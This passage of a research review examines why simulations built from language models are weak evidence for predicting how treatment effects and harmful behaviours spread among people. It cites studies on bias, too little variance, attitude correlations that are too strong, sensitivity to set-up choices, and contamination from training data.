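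*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple regressions did, but their errors in the treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

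Li and Ji used small models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate real participants from detailed profiles and still found substantial bias in the estimated effects for two experiments that varied how a choice was worded.

Predicting how behaviour spreads is even harder, because spread also depends on how much people vary. *Bias Cascade* (2026) notes that simulated answers can match the human average while varying too little. Suppose people's thresholds for adopting a harmful habit average 25%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Under Granovetter's rule, the habit spreads to nearly everyone. A simulation with the correct average but a standard deviation of 10 points would predict that fewer than 1% adopt it.

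Simulations can also misrepresent how people influence each other. In Li and Ji's data, people's beliefs about climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with what they did. In one model's simulated answers, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. Simulated users may therefore act on a friend's argument when real people would only agree with it. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) finds that models simulating who believes misinformation similarly overstate the role of attitudes and neglect social networks.

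Even a correct final result is weak evidence, because a simulation can produce it for the wrong reasons. *Bias Cascade* points out that the rules for who sees what, and when, may affect the outcome more than anything the simulated users say to each other. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) adds that small choices in the set-up can cause large differences as users interact repeatedly. A developer that finds that a harm dies out in a simulation should at least check whether this still happens with a different model, prompt or network.

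Training simulated users on real conversations introduces another error when developers want to test a new system. In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, an old assistant recommended two products equally often. Customers bought one product 80% of the time when it was recommended and the other 20%, so half of all conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant always recommends the better product and should succeed 80% of the time. But if developers train the simulated customers on recorded conversations labeled by how they ended, the simulation still predicts a purchase in only 50% of conversations. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest using only customer traits that were fixed before the conversation, or updating a customer's state from what has happened so far.

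Simulations are more dependable for checking an experimental design than for predicting harm. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) explains that a real experiment produces only one outcome, so researchers never see the true effect they are trying to estimate. In a simulation, such as the dating forum of Overman and colleagues, researchers can see that effect and check which design's estimate comes closest to it.

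Before trusting a simulation's forecast of spread, a developer would have to compare it with an experiment in which real people influenced each other. Centola's health forum would be a natural choice, since the simulation should show wider spread in clustered networks than in random ones, as the experiment did. But Centola's results may have been in the language model's training data. Batistoni and colleagues raise this possibility for GPT-4o, whose estimate of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment matched the published result better than the 4.7 points in their comparison group. A convincing check would need a new experiment whose results were not yet public.
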